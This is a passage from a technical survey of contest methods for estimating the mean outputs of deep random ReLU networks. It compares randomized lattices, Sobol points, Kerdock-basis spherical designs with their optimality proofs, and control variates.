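A rank-1 lattice takes equal steps in a fixed direction and wraps around whenever it leaves the cube:

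uₖ = frac(k·z/N + Δ), for k = 0, …, N − 1.

Here frac takes the fractional part of each coordinate, z is a vector of integers called the generating vector, and Δ is a random shift, uniform on the cube and the same for all N points. A Korobov lattice builds z from the powers of a single multiplier a, so that z = (1, a, a², …) modulo N. Some contest entrants replaced z/N with the fractional parts of the square roots of the first 256 primes. This gives a Kronecker sequence, although the entrants call it a lattice. Adding more points to the sequence doesn't move the earlier ones.

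The random shift makes the estimate unbiased. Adding a uniform random number to a fixed number and taking the fractional part gives a uniform random number. The coordinates of Δ are independent, so each uₖ is uniform on the cube and xₖ = Φ⁻¹(uₖ) is a vector of independent standard normals. Therefore E[f(xₖ)] = μ for every k. The average over k also has expectation μ, even though the points depend on each other, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* includes a numerical check comparing 60 shifts with a reference of 4 million samples, and none of the 64 output neurons tested was off by more than three standard errors.

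The proof holds for any generating vector, so tuning the vector cannot bias the estimate. It can change the variance a great deal, as a Fourier series shows. Let f̂(h) be the Fourier coefficients of the network's output as a function of u, with h running over integer vectors. Averaging a Fourier wave over the lattice gives zero unless h·z is a multiple of N, and in that case all N points have the same value. Hence

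- lattice variance = Σ |f̂(h)|², over nonzero h with h·z a multiple of N;
- plain sampling variance = (1/N) Σ |f̂(h)|², over all nonzero h.

Roughly one vector in N satisfies the lattice condition. If these vectors miss the large coefficients, the lattice estimate has lower variance than plain sampling, but if they hit them, its variance can be much higher. Where the function's variance is spread thinly over a huge number of coefficients, the lattice estimate's variance is about 1/N of it, the same as with plain sampling. A deep network probably has both concentrated and thinly spread variance, in which case QMC would reduce the estimate's variance by a constant factor, but that variance would still fall at the ordinary 1/N rate.

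A function's Fourier coefficients shrink slowly if its values at u = 0 and u = 1 differ, as they do here because Φ⁻¹ runs from minus to plus infinity. The tent fold, u → 1 − |2u − 1|, rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, so the folded function matches at both ends. The fold maps uniform numbers to uniform numbers, so a sampler can apply it after the shift and remain unbiased. On eight networks of shape 256 × 32, amalgonim found that the fold raised a Korobov lattice's gain over plain sampling from 1.39 to 1.63.

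### Gains on 256 × 32 networks

In a larger test on 24 networks, with six shifts each and 6,178 forward passes per estimate, amalgonim's folded lattice was 1.73 times as efficient as plain sampling, based on an average of paired ratios. Averaging the MSEs over the networks first gives 8.76 × 10⁻⁶ for plain sampling and 3.66 × 10⁻⁶ for the lattice. The ratio of these averages is higher, at 2.4, probably because the hardest networks dominate them. The 1.73 is very close to the 1.74 calculated above for a point set that removes only degrees 1 and 2, but the measurements are too noisy for the match to be strong evidence.

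amalgonim also compared several point sets on 40 networks with five randomizations each. The gains are relative to plain sampling with the same number of forward passes. "Mirror points" means that the sampler uses antithetic pairs.

| Point set | Gain at 32,768 passes | Gain at 65,536 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice with tent fold | 1.64 | 1.87 |
| Lattice with tent fold and mirror points | 1.74 | 1.61 |
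| Scrambled Sobol | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Scrambled Sobol with mirror points | 1.91 | 2.02 |
| Scrambled Sobol with tent fold | 1.61 | 1.76 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 5–6%, so the test doesn't reliably show whether the lattice or the Sobol points perform better. Another entrant's post, *A calibrated account of the sampling plateau, plus two negative results*, reports a gain of 1.91 for Sobol points with mirror images at 40,960 samples. It also puts the variance of a single plain sample at about 0.0405, which can be used to estimate gains for entrants who published only their MSE.

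Entrants got conflicting results with lattices. *Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* reports that the square-root-of-primes lattice tied with scrambled Sobol points, while a Korobov lattice was much worse and very sensitive to N. In amalgonim's tests, six Korobov multipliers had gains between 0.91 and 1.52 at 3,229 points, but the square-root-of-primes sequence had a gain of 0.3, or about three times the error of plain sampling. Kiraz (2026), in *Compute-Aware Randomized QMC for Deep ReLU Mean Estimation*, measured an MSE of 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ with 20,000 square-root-of-primes points. Plain sampling would have about 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the gain is around 1.9. The square-root-of-primes lattice therefore worked in two of the three reports, and amalgonim's poor result with it remains unexplained.

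The poor Korobov result could be due to a programming error. amalgonim describes three that look just like a bad lattice:

- With N set to 32,767, which is not prime, the MSE was more than six times that of plain sampling.
- For some N, the powers of the multiplier repeat within 256 coordinates, so that some coordinates are copies of others. At N = 6,337 this made the error spike fivefold.
- Above about 4,000 points, single-precision arithmetic rounds the product of k and z and moves the points.

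The choice of generating vector can also matter when the program is correct. Kiraz replaced the square roots with a generalization of the golden ratio and got an MSE of 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ at the same 20,000 points, which is twice the MSE with square roots and no better than plain sampling. This is possibly because, in the usual version of this generator, neighbouring entries differ by less than 0.3% in 256 dimensions, so neighbouring coordinates move almost in step. amalgonim found no clear difference between the golden-ratio generator and a Korobov lattice in a sampler that also whitened its inputs and used mirror points. Whitening removes correlations between coordinates, so it may have fixed this problem.

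More elaborate constructions did not improve on the simple Korobov lattice. amalgonim tried three generating vectors optimized one component at a time for a standard error criterion, and their MSEs were within 3% of the lattice's, a difference well within the noise. Interlaced Sobol points, which converge faster on very smooth functions, had errors 36% higher than the lattice at order 2 and 60% higher at order 3.

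QMC's gains overlap with those of whitening and simple control variates. When amalgonim replaced the independent inputs of a whitened, paired sampler with a lattice, the sampler's efficiency on eight networks barely changed, at 0.97 ± 0.07 times the original.

### Why mirror points can hurt a lattice

Kiraz compared a lattice of 27,000 points with one in which mirror images replaced half of the points. The mirror images raised the MSE from 8.49 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁶, with almost the same compute.

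A good lattice already removes most of degree 1, so mirrors mainly help by cancelling the odd degrees from 3 upwards, which make up 31.3% of the variance. But mirrors also halve the number of distinct points, which doubles the effect of everything they don't cancel. If the lattice removed all of degree 2 in both cases, mirrors would slightly reduce the variance per forward pass, from 57.4% of V to 2 × 26.1% = 52.2%. A real lattice leaves some of degree 2 behind, and mirrors double that too, so they increase the variance if more than about 29% of degree 2 remains. Halving the number of lattice points makes this more likely, because fewer points cover the pairs of coordinates less evenly.

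With a plain variance of 0.0405, Kiraz's two results correspond to gains of about 1.77 and 1.37. The lower gain is consistent with a lattice that removes less than half of the degree-2 variance. But each result comes from a single graded run on 50 networks, so part of the difference may be noise. In amalgonim's paired test on 24 networks, the gain also fell, from 1.73 to 1.46. In the table above, mirrors reduced the lattice's gain at 65,536 passes but raised it slightly at 32,768, while Sobol points did slightly better with mirrors at both counts. This may be because Sobol points remove more of the degree-2 variance. If they removed all of it, adding mirrors would give a gain of 1.92, close to the 1.91 and 2.02 in the table.

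Some lattices already contain the mirror image of every point. If N is even and the Korobov multiplier is odd, points k and k + N/2 are exactly half a unit apart in every coordinate, and the tent fold turns them into x and −x. amalgonim noticed this after writing a program that added mirror images to such a lattice and therefore evaluated every input twice.

### Sample count and the rate of convergence

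Kiraz submitted the square-root-of-primes lattice at six sample counts. The last column is calculated from the others. For plain sampling, it would be about 0.0405 in every row.

| Points | Share of budget | Final-layer MSE | Score | MSE × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 18.9% | 2.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0255 |
| 18,500 | 29.0% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.35 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0213 |
| 20,000 | 31.4% | 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0212 |
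| 21,200 | 33.2% | 1.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0218 |
| 27,000 | 42.3% | 8.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.59 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0229 |
| 40,000 | 62.6% | 6.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.83 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0245 |

The raw error kept falling as the number of points increased, but the score was best at 20,000 points. Doubling to 40,000 points cut the MSE by 42% but made the score 15% worse. Kiraz concludes that about 20,000 points is right for this lattice.

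The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the smooth curve. The score follows the last column, which varies by only 20%. amalgonim measured 8% noise on 100 networks, which would be about 11% on 50. The six runs also overlap, because each network's shift is fixed and a longer run starts with the same points as a shorter one. If a stretch of points before 20,000 happened to give a low error, it would lower the error at all the neighbouring counts. Over the whole range, the MSE falls as N^−1.03, almost exactly the rate of plain sampling.

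Other measured exponents are also near 1, and none is close to the nominal 2. amalgonim found 1.08 for scrambled Sobol points between 2,048 and 32,768 samples. A lattice sampler with mirror points gave 1.01 both in four graded submissions and in a test on four networks that went up to 3.1 million pairs. Two submissions of a later version gave 1.26, but their sample counts differed by only 11%, so a little noise could change the exponent a lot. The later version also generated its lattice in single precision, and at 40,361 points rounding had moved 74% of the coordinates, so its results don't describe a true lattice.

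We don't yet know whether QMC converges slightly faster than 1/N on these networks. Many of the comparisons, including Kiraz's tests of mirror points and the golden ratio, used only one sample count, so they can't show whether a gain comes from a constant factor or a faster rate. If the exponent were 1.1, the gain over plain sampling would grow by only 27% between 6,000 and 65,000 points. Because each gain is uncertain by 5–6%, detecting that growth would require testing the same networks at several widely spaced sample counts, with many independent shifts at each.

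## Fixed point sets on the sphere

Lattices and Sobol points spread evenly over a cube, but a normal input is equally likely to point in any direction. In a ReLU network without biases, the input's length can be averaged out exactly, as described earlier, so the mean output is 15.984 times the average of f over the unit sphere in n = 256 dimensions. Several Phase 1 entrants estimated this average with one fixed set of directions that integrates every polynomial up to degree 5 exactly. A set of points and weights with this kind of exactness is called a cubature rule.

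### Spherical designs

A spherical design of degree t is a finite set of unit vectors such that the unweighted average of any polynomial of degree t or less over the set equals its average over the whole sphere. For example, the corners of a regular hexagon form a design of degree 5 in two dimensions.

If the set contains −u for every u, all odd-degree terms average to zero, as they do on the sphere. A mirrored set therefore has degree 5 if it is exact for degrees 2 and 4, which means that for every unit vector a,

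average of (u·a)² = 1/n and average of (u·a)⁴ = 3/(n(n + 2)).

Any orthonormal basis meets the first condition, because the squared components of a add up to 1, but no single basis meets the second. If a is one of the basis vectors, the average fourth power is 1/n, which is too high. If a is equally far from all of them, the average is 1/n², which is too low. Combining many bases can make these high and low values offset each other.

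### The 129 Kerdock bases

Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every vector of one has the same inner product, up to sign, with every vector of the other. In n = 256 dimensions this inner product is ±1/√256 = ±1/16. At most n/2 + 1 = 129 real bases can be mutually unbiased, and a construction based on Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, gives all 129.

The first basis consists of the coordinate axes. The other 128 come from the Walsh-Hadamard matrix H, a 256 × 256 matrix of ±1 entries whose rows are orthogonal. Multiplying every row of H by a vector c of 256 signs, entry by entry, and dividing by 16 gives an orthonormal basis whose entries are all ±1/16, so it is unbiased relative to the axes. Two such bases, with signs c and c′, are mutually unbiased if H times the entrywise product of c and c′ is a vector whose entries are all ±16.

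The Kerdock construction computes each sign from the eight binary digits of its position, using a quadratic form with a symmetric 8 × 8 binary matrix that has zeros on the diagonal. Two bases are mutually unbiased if the difference of their matrices has full rank. Two matrices with the same first row cannot meet this condition, because their difference has a row of zeros. The first row has seven free digits, so a set in which every pair meets the condition can contain at most 2⁷ = 128 matrices, and the Kerdock construction reaches this maximum.

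With both signs, the 129 bases contain 2 × 129 × 256 = 66,048 directions. This equals n(n + 2), so the second condition requires the fourth powers to add up to exactly 3. If a is in the set, a and −a contribute 2, the rest of their basis contributes nothing, and the 65,536 directions in the other bases contribute (1/16)⁴ = 1/65,536 each, or 1 in total. Checking only directions in the set is enough, because the sum of (u·v)⁴ over all pairs then equals its theoretical minimum, which only sets exact at degree 4 reach. skibidi toilet confirmed this numerically to eight decimals. Any mirrored design of degree 5 in this dimension has at least n(n + 1) = 65,792 points, so the Kerdock set is within 0.39% of the smallest possible size.

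skye_nygaard and konstantin_baltsat (2026), in *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, built the same set independently, and their graded entries had MSEs of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.43 × 10⁻⁷. By the end of Phase 1, *A technique census of Phase 1* counted four complete builds. Bulzan, in *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, used it too. According to the census, Bulzan suspects that entrants converged on similar constructions partly because they relied on similar language models.

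### Rules for the full normal distribution

A rule that is exact for the normal distribution itself must also handle the input's length. The standard degree-5 rule is a Smolyak sparse grid, which combines one-dimensional rules of one, two and three points. It uses the origin, four points on each axis, and four points in the plane of each pair of axes. The total is

1 + 4n + 4·n(n − 1)/2 = 2n² + 2n + 1 = 131,585 points.

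At 4.19 million FLOPs per forward pass, these take about twice the Phase 1 budget.

A smaller degree-5 rule for the normal distribution, with only 66,049 points, places the Kerdock directions at length √258 with a total weight of 256/258 and gives the remaining weight to the origin. But the network's output is proportional to the input's length, which is not a polynomial in the coordinates, so the rule does not average it exactly. It replaces the correct mean length of 15.984 with 256/√258 = 15.938, which makes every estimated mean 0.29% too low. That error alone gives an MSE of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, about 30 times that of the Kerdock entries. Separating out the length is therefore more accurate than using a sparse grid and takes less computation.

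### A cheap first layer

With ordinary matrix multiplication, 66,048 forward passes through 32 layers would take 101.8% of the Phase 1 budget. The structure of the bases almost eliminates the first layer's computation, which brings the total just under the limit.

A fast Walsh-Hadamard transform multiplies a vector by H using only additions and subtractions. It splits the 256 numbers into two halves, replaces them with their sums and differences, and repeats this within each half. The eight rounds take 256 operations each, or 2,048 in total, which is 64 times fewer than the roughly 131,000 in an ordinary matrix-vector multiplication. To get the first-layer values for one Kerdock basis, the program flips the signs of the weight matrix's rows according to c and transforms each column. The coordinate basis takes even less work because its first-layer values are the rescaled weights.

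As with any antithetic pairs, the first-layer values for one half of the set also give those for its mirror images. skibidi toilet extends this saving to the second layer, where the two halves differ only by a linear term. Another Walsh-Hadamard transform can compute this term from the product of the first two weight matrices.

The layers after the first have no such structure. With ordinary matrix multiplication in these layers, skye_nygaard's entry used 98.86% of the budget. Strassen-Winograd multiplication, an exact method that needs fewer multiplications for large matrices, reduced this to 64.27% and left the MSE unchanged.

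### Measured accuracy and the dispute over the last basis

For a fixed orientation of the set, the estimate has no variance, and all of its MSE is squared bias. Rotating the set at random for each run makes the estimate unbiased and turns the same average error into variance. skibidi toilet instead randomly permutes the coordinates and flips their signs, which takes less compute. On eight networks with 32 orientations each, this left no detectable bias.

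Two studies compared the set with other samplers on 256 × 32 networks. In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge Phase 1*, Team Puffi used 50 networks and plain equal-weight averages at the same nominal compute. They call the comparison exploratory because they had already used these networks during development. In *The missing basis was not the mechanism*, ely2sh (2026) used 200 networks not used in development, with 16 rotations or randomizations of each point set, and corrected the first-layer means exactly in every case. The table gives each MSE relative to that of the 128 Kerdock bases without the coordinate axes.

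| Point set | Team Puffi | ely2sh |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal inputs | 2.36 | – |
| Scrambled Sobol with mirror points | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Rotated simplex | 1.35 | – |
| Independent random bases | – | 1.29 |
| Signed Hadamard bases | 1.02 | 1.29 |
| 128 Kerdock bases | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 129 bases | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The groups agree about Sobol points but disagree about the last basis, which reduces the error by 19% in one comparison and 0.9% in the other. They also disagree about Hadamard bases whose signs don't follow the Kerdock pattern.

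The smaller figure for the last basis is much more plausible. A single basis has an MSE very roughly 128 times that of 128 bases combined, but it gets only 1/129 of the weight. Even if its errors were exactly opposite to those of the other bases in every network, adding it would reduce the MSE by only about 18%. Rotation also adds a lot of noise. ely2sh found that the MSE on one network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 across ten rotations, and Team Puffi do not mention averaging over rotations. An unlucky orientation of their 128 bases would help to explain both disagreements.

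The gain over plain sampling is 2.36 for 128 bases in Team Puffi's comparison and 2.9 for all 129. skibidi toilet measured a gain of 2.27 for the full set, on 30 networks with six orientations each. The best Sobol sampler from amalgonim had a gain of 2.02 with almost the same number of points.

### Two optimality results

ely2sh originally justified a 128-basis entry by its exactness at degree 5, then noticed that the coordinate basis was missing. With 65,536 points, the set is too small to be a degree-5 design at all. Since the missing basis made so little difference, ely2sh looked for another explanation and proved that mutual unbiasedness itself is optimal among sets made of orthonormal bases.

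The proof treats the network as infinitely wide and averages the squared error over random weights. Let κ_L be the function κ from the section on antithetic pairs, applied L times, and let J_L(t) = [κ_L(t) + κ_L(−t)]/2. For N directions u₁, …, u_N and their mirror images, all with equal weight, the expected squared error is

(1/N²) Σ J_L(uᵢ·uⱼ) − q_L, summed over all i and j,

where q_L is the same for every point set. The power series of κ has no negative coefficients, and applying κ repeatedly preserves this property. Averaging over mirror images removes the odd powers, so J_L is a strictly convex function of the squared inner product s = t².

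Pairs within a basis always contribute the same amount, because their inner products are 0 or 1. For two different bases, the squared inner products average 1/n regardless of how the bases are oriented. Because this average is fixed, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of a strictly convex function of the squared inner products is lowest when they all equal 1/n, which is the definition of mutually unbiased bases. The result holds at every depth and for any number of bases, as long as that many mutually unbiased bases exist.

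At 32 layers, the theory predicts that adding the last basis reduces the MSE by a factor of 1.0093, and ely2sh measured 1.0091. The theory underestimates how much the Kerdock bases improve on other point sets. It predicts 1.19 times their error for independent random bases and 1.24 times for Sobol points, but the measured ratios were 1.29 and 1.36. The predicted ratio for random bases is much larger in shallow networks, at 2.42 after one layer and 1.67 after eight.

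The theory also helps explain why using only part of the set is inefficient. The predictions for 128 and 129 bases imply that 97 bases should have 1.39 times the error of the full set, slightly more than the 1.33 expected from the point count alone. skibidi toilet measured a ratio of 1.44 ± 0.03. skye_nygaard found a larger increase, with the MSE rising from 1.76 × 10⁻⁷ for 129 bases to 3.22 × 10⁻⁷ for 96 and 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ for 32. The orientation may have favored the full set in that test, because skye_nygaard had selected it on development networks. In both tests the error rose faster than the compute fell, so dropping bases worsened the contest score.

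A second theorem covers a much wider class of rules. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports a proof by the entrant kaileh57 that no fixed rule with nonnegative weights and at most 66,048 points can have an expected squared error more than 0.0233% below that of the full Kerdock set. The proof again assumes an infinitely wide network, here with 32 layers.

The proof uses a linear-programming bound, a standard tool for showing that point sets are close to optimal. It replaces the kernel κ_L with a degree-5 polynomial that touches the kernel at three inner products and lies below it elsewhere. kaileh57 showed that such a polynomial exists at every depth, because the sixth derivative of κ_L is positive. The polynomial's average over all pairs of points has a known lower bound, which is also a lower bound on the kernel's average. The weights must be nonnegative because a negative weight would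 reverse the inequality for some pairs. kaileh57 checked the 32-layer case with interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds rounding errors.

Neither theorem covers sets chosen to suit a particular network. The second also doesn't cover sets with negative weights, although a small numerical search by kaileh57 found no benefit from them. Both theorems concern averages over idealized networks, and kaileh57's graded MSE of 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ was 14% below the theoretical average for the Kerdock set.

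More points can still reduce the error. When skibidi toilet doubled the number of points, the MSE fell to 0.545 ± 0.053 times its former value. pranay212 (2026, *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651*) got a lower graded MSE of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with a related fixed set, an orthogonal array in which every combination of four signs occurs equally often. But according to the census, this entry used 56,000 mirrored pairs, or 112,000 points, and its MSE times its number of points is about the same as for the Kerdock set.

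### High polynomial degrees

The Kerdock set removes every part of the error up to degree 5, so a polynomial control variate of the same degree has nothing left to correct. But at even degrees from 6 upwards, the set is hardly better than random mirrored directions. skibidi toilet gives a short proof for degree 6, where the error depends on the sum of (u·v)⁶ over all pairs of points. Each point contributes 1 when paired with itself and 1 when paired with its mirror image, so the sum is at least 2 × 66,048 = 132,096 for any mirrored set of this size. The Kerdock set's sum is 132,354, only 0.195% higher. A design of degree 6 would need at least 2,861,952 points, 43 times as many.

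On the 30 networks, the variance per point was 0.0290 for random mirrored directions and 0.0185 for the Kerdock set. The Kerdock set's exactness at degrees 2 and 4 therefore removed 36% of the variance left after mirroring. The other 64% came from even degrees of 6 or more.

trim_qewas (2026), in *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class*, measured the degrees in a different way. The method runs the network on pairs of inputs with a chosen correlation ρ. The part of the output with polynomial degree k then contributes ρᵏ times its variance to the covariance of the two outputs, so repeating the measurement for several values of ρ separates the degrees. Degrees 1 to 6 held about 34%, 29%, 11%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the variance, in addition to the 10–16% at degree 7 or above mentioned in the previous section.

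The kinks cause most of this high-degree tail, because polynomials approximate sharp corners poorly. trim_qewas replaced the ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner. In three networks, the share at degree 7 and above fell from 15–19% to 2–6%, although 55–66% of the variance was still nonlinear.

A rule that removed all degrees up to 6 and did no better than plain sampling on the rest would gain at most a factor of 6 to 10, given a tail of 10–16%. trim_qewas puts the limit at 7–9 and applies it to exactness at any degree. Exactness at higher degrees would in fact remove more of the tail, but the number of points required grows too quickly for this to be practical.

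The Kerdock measurements suggest a lower ceiling. Mirroring halves the number of independent directions, so the set's variance should be about twice the share of variance in even degrees from 6 upwards. A gain of 2.3 to 2.9 over plain sampling puts that share at 17–22%. But trim_qewas's figures leave at most about 17% for all degrees from 6 upwards, including the odd ones. If the odd degrees account for about as much variance as the even ones, the ceiling is nearer 3. The two sets of measurements used different networks, and nobody has reconciled them.

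### Reweighting the bases for each network

The optimality theorems apply only to fixed rules, so they do not cover a rule that weights the bases differently for each network. Each of the 129 bases, with its mirror images, gives an estimate of the 256 output means, and the Kerdock rule weights these estimates equally. Bulzan ran an oracle test that used the true means to choose the best weights for each network. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that this removed 95.64% of the error.

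Some of that is overfitting. Weights that add up to 1 have 128 free parameters, enough to remove about half of 256 unrelated errors. Bulzan also fitted the weights on some outputs and tested them on others, where they still removed about 82% of the error, a gain of 5.5. This is probably because the outputs' errors are correlated. trim_qewas found that the activations in the last layer vary along only about three effective directions, so the true means of some outputs reveal much of the error in the rest.

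A real estimator can't fit its weights to the true means, because it doesn't know them. When Bulzan chose the weights using an analytic estimate instead, the adjustment removed only 1.115% of the error. Its cosine with the oracle's adjustment was 0.018, no better than expected for two random directions in 128 dimensions. The analytic estimate was probably too inaccurate to help. At this network shape, skibidi toilet measured an MSE of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ for cumulant propagation with K = 2, and 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ with K = 3, which took three times the budget. Both are far higher than the Kerdock set's error, so any difference between the Kerdock and analytic estimates is mostly analytic error.

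Choosing a subset of the bases has the same problem. Using the true means, Team Puffi found selections of a few dozen bases with lower error than the full set, and one selection of 38 had an MSE of 5.47 × 10⁻⁸, according to the census. The team then tried herding, which adds bases one at a time to bring the average of some observable features close to a reference value. The features matched better, but the final MSE did not consistently fall.

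No set of directions seems to work unusually well for every network. trim_qewas tested 96 sample sets on eight networks and found that a set's performance on half of the networks did not predict its performance on the other half. skibidi toilet found an apparent gain of 17.7% from choosing the best of many random orientations on 50 networks, but rejected the result because luck in that choice would explain it.

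trim_qewas gives a reason why such signals are hard to find. Under random rotation, the average error is zero for every network, so nothing computed from the weights alone can predict which way a particular set of directions will err. In a related test of settings tuned to each network, the best setting depended on the sign of the sampling error, while the statistics available to the estimator were quadratic in that error and so could not reveal its sign.

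This doesn't rule out a signal that combines the weights with the particular directions used. The census cites an entry with an MSE of 3.63 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the usual Kerdock error. It suggests that the entry may use such a signal, since the improvement is close to the factor of 5.5 in Bulzan's test. The entry's author has not published the method, and a hybrid with an analytic estimate could also fall outside both theorems.

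## Control variates whose mean is known exactly

A control variate corrects the results computed from the sampled inputs, whereas whitening and evenly spread point sets reduce the error by controlling which inputs the network receives. It is a second quantity h(x), computed on the same inputs as the network's output f(x), whose true mean θ has an exact formula. If the sample average of h is above θ, and h tends to rise and fall with f, then the sample average of f is probably too high as well. Subtracting part of h's excess from the average of f should bring it closer to its true mean.

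### The estimator and its best coefficient

With averages f̄ and h̄ over N independent inputs, the estimate is

f̄ − β·(h̄ − θ).

It is unbiased for any fixed coefficient β, since h̄ − θ averages to zero. Its variance is

[Var(f) − 2β·Cov(f, h) + β²·Var(h)] / N,

which is lowest at β* = Cov(f, h) / Var(h). There it equals (1 − ρ²)·V/N, where ρ is the correlation between f and h, so the gain is 1/(1 − ρ²). Only high correlations help much: the gain is 1.33 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. The coefficient itself needs less care. If β is off by a fraction ε, the remaining variance is 1 − ρ²(1 − ε²) times V, so a 20% error loses only 4% of the reduction. The control does harm if β has the wrong sign or is more than twice β*.

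For a single ReLU with a standard normal input x, the control variate h(x) = x has mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance with the ReLU is E[x·ReLU(x)] = 1/2, so β* = 1/2. The ReLU has variance 0.341, which gives ρ² = 0.25/0.341 = 0.73 and ρ = 0.86. The remaining variance is 0.091, a gain of 3.75. Subtracting x/2 from the ReLU leaves its even part, |x|/2, so the control removes the same odd part that an antithetic pair cancels. The control needs one evaluation and the pair needs two, so its gain is twice the pair's 1.9.

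A second control, x² with mean 1, removes another 0.080 from the variance and leaves 0.011. Whitened pairs reach the same variance but need two evaluations instead of one.

### Several controls and the bias from fitting

With J controls, β and h become vectors, and the best coefficients, β* = Cov(h, h)⁻¹·Cov(h, f), are those of a least-squares regression of f on the controls. The regression explains a share R² of the variance, leaving 1 − R². *Control variates for variance-reduced ratio of means estimators* (2025) cites a 1965 work by Hammersley as one of the earliest descriptions of the method, under the name "regression estimator".

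The true covariances are rarely available, so in practice one fits the regression to the samples. The estimate is still a weighted average of the sampled outputs, with weights that make the weighted average of each control equal its known mean exactly. The weights don't depend on f, so one set works for all 256 outputs of a network.

Fitting the coefficient adds a small bias. Hickernell, Lemieux and Owen (2005), in *Control Variates for Quasi-Monte Carlo*, write the extra error as (β̂ − β*)·(h̄ − θ), where β̂ is the fitted coefficient. Both factors shrink like 1/√N, so the product shrinks like 1/N, but its mean is generally not zero because both factors come from the same samples. In the ReLU example with the linear control, the bias is about −0.4/N. At N = 1,000, its square is less than 0.2% of the variance. More generally, for a ReLU network without constant terms and with every input as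 a control, the leading term of the bias is −μ/N, where μ is the mean output.

Cross-fitting removes the bias by dividing the samples into groups and correcting each group with coefficients fitted on the others. Given those coefficients, h̄ − θ in the group still has mean zero, so the estimate is exactly unbiased. The groups must be independent, so each needs its own randomization; two blocks of one shifted lattice would share the same random shift.

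Fitting too many controls can add more variance than they remove. Fitting J coefficients on N samples multiplies the remaining variance by about N/(N − J). With 65,000 samples, the 256 linear controls increase it by only 0.4%. The linear and quadratic functions of 256 inputs together have 33,152 coefficients, and fitting them all about doubles it. According to amalgonim's breakdown, degrees 1 and 2 account for 42.6% of the variance of a 256 × 32 network, so using all these controls would leave about 2 × 57.4% = 115% of the original variance.

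### Exact means in a random network

Every polynomial in the inputs has a mean that is known exactly. For example, each input xⱼ and each product of two different inputs has mean 0, and each squared input has mean 1. The means of the first-layer activations and their pairwise products are also known exactly, from the formulas given earlier, but there are no such formulas from the second layer on.

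trim_qewas (2026), in *The Compendium*, lists four exact facts and the gain from using each one: the second moments of the input (2.34, through whitening), its fourth moments (1.00), its mean length (0.74, a loss) and the first-layer means (1.14). The write-up concludes that there is no fifth. That is too strict, and not only because it omits the products of first-layer activations. Stein's identity provides an unlimited supply of controls. For a standard normal x and any well-behaved vector function Φ, integration by parts gives

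E[∇·Φ(x) − x·Φ(x)] = 0,

where ∇·Φ is the sum of the derivatives ∂Φⱼ/∂xⱼ.

trim_qewas tested one control of this type, with Φ set to the gradient of f. If a network's output is proportional to the length of its input, then x·∇f = f, so E[f] = E[Δf], where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so Δf is zero except at the kinks. This control had a correlation of only 0.117 and a gain of 1.014, and it tripled the compute.

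Linear controls take much less computation. The input covariance is the identity, so fitting the coefficients only requires multiplying the inputs by the outputs, which is about as much work as one layer, or 3% of the total for a 32-layer network. The coefficients can also be computed from the weights, by multiplying the weight matrices together and replacing each ReLU with its average slope, which is the probability that the neuron is on. The same calculation can start from the first-layer activations. Errors in the slopes make the coefficients less effective but cannot bias the estimate, because the control's mean is exact for any coefficients.

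### Why the controls weaken with depth

The function κ from the section on antithetic pairs gives the share of the variance that a linear control can remove in a very wide network. As in trim_qewas's measurement of the polynomial degrees, a part of degree k contributes in proportion to cᵏ, so the linear part corresponds to the slope at c = 0. Dividing by the total variance gives

linear share = κ′(c₀)·κ′(c₁)·…·κ′(c_{L−1}) / (1 − c_L), with κ′(c) = 1 − arccos(c)/π.

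Here c₀ = 0 and c_l is the cosine between unrelated inputs after l layers. The share falls from 73% after one layer, as in the ReLU example, to 30% after 8 layers and 11% after 32. The best possible gain at these depths falls from 3.75 to 1.43 to 1.12.

Real networks of width 256 keep a larger linear part. After 32 layers, amalgonim estimated it at 24.5% and trim_qewas at about 34%. These shares correspond to correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 and would allow gains of 1.32 and 1.52, respectively.

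Controls from later layers would reduce the variance far more. trim_qewas fitted the output as a linear function of the activations at different layers, and R² was 0.44 at the first layer, 0.88 halfway through and 0.99 just before the output. Controls with these fits would reduce the variance by factors of about 1.8, 8 and 100. But the means are known exactly only at the first layer, 31 layers before the output.

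Even the gain of 1.8 is available only to a sampler that starts from independent inputs. amalgonim considered every surrogate that keeps the ReLUs in the first layer and is linear afterwards, the most complicated type whose exact mean amalgonim could write down, and put the limit on the gain at 1.11. The earlier oracle test on the first-layer means gave the same number. The limit is probably below 1.8 because amalgonim's sampler had already removed most of the linear and quadratic variance by other means.

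*Unbiased randomized-QMC + Rao-Blackwell for post-ReLU activation means* reports similar results for controls added to a lattice sampler on 256 × 32 networks. Linear controls based on the inputs or on the first layer had gains of 1.0 to 1.2. Setting the slopes with a more accurate covariance calculation left the gain at about 1.0.

### Overlap with better samplers

The correction β·(h̄ − θ) is zero for any β if the sampler already makes h̄ equal to θ. An antithetic pair contains x and −x, so every odd control, including every linear one, averages to exactly zero over the pair, and only even controls can help. Whitening the samples as well makes their second moments exact, so quadratic controls can't help either.

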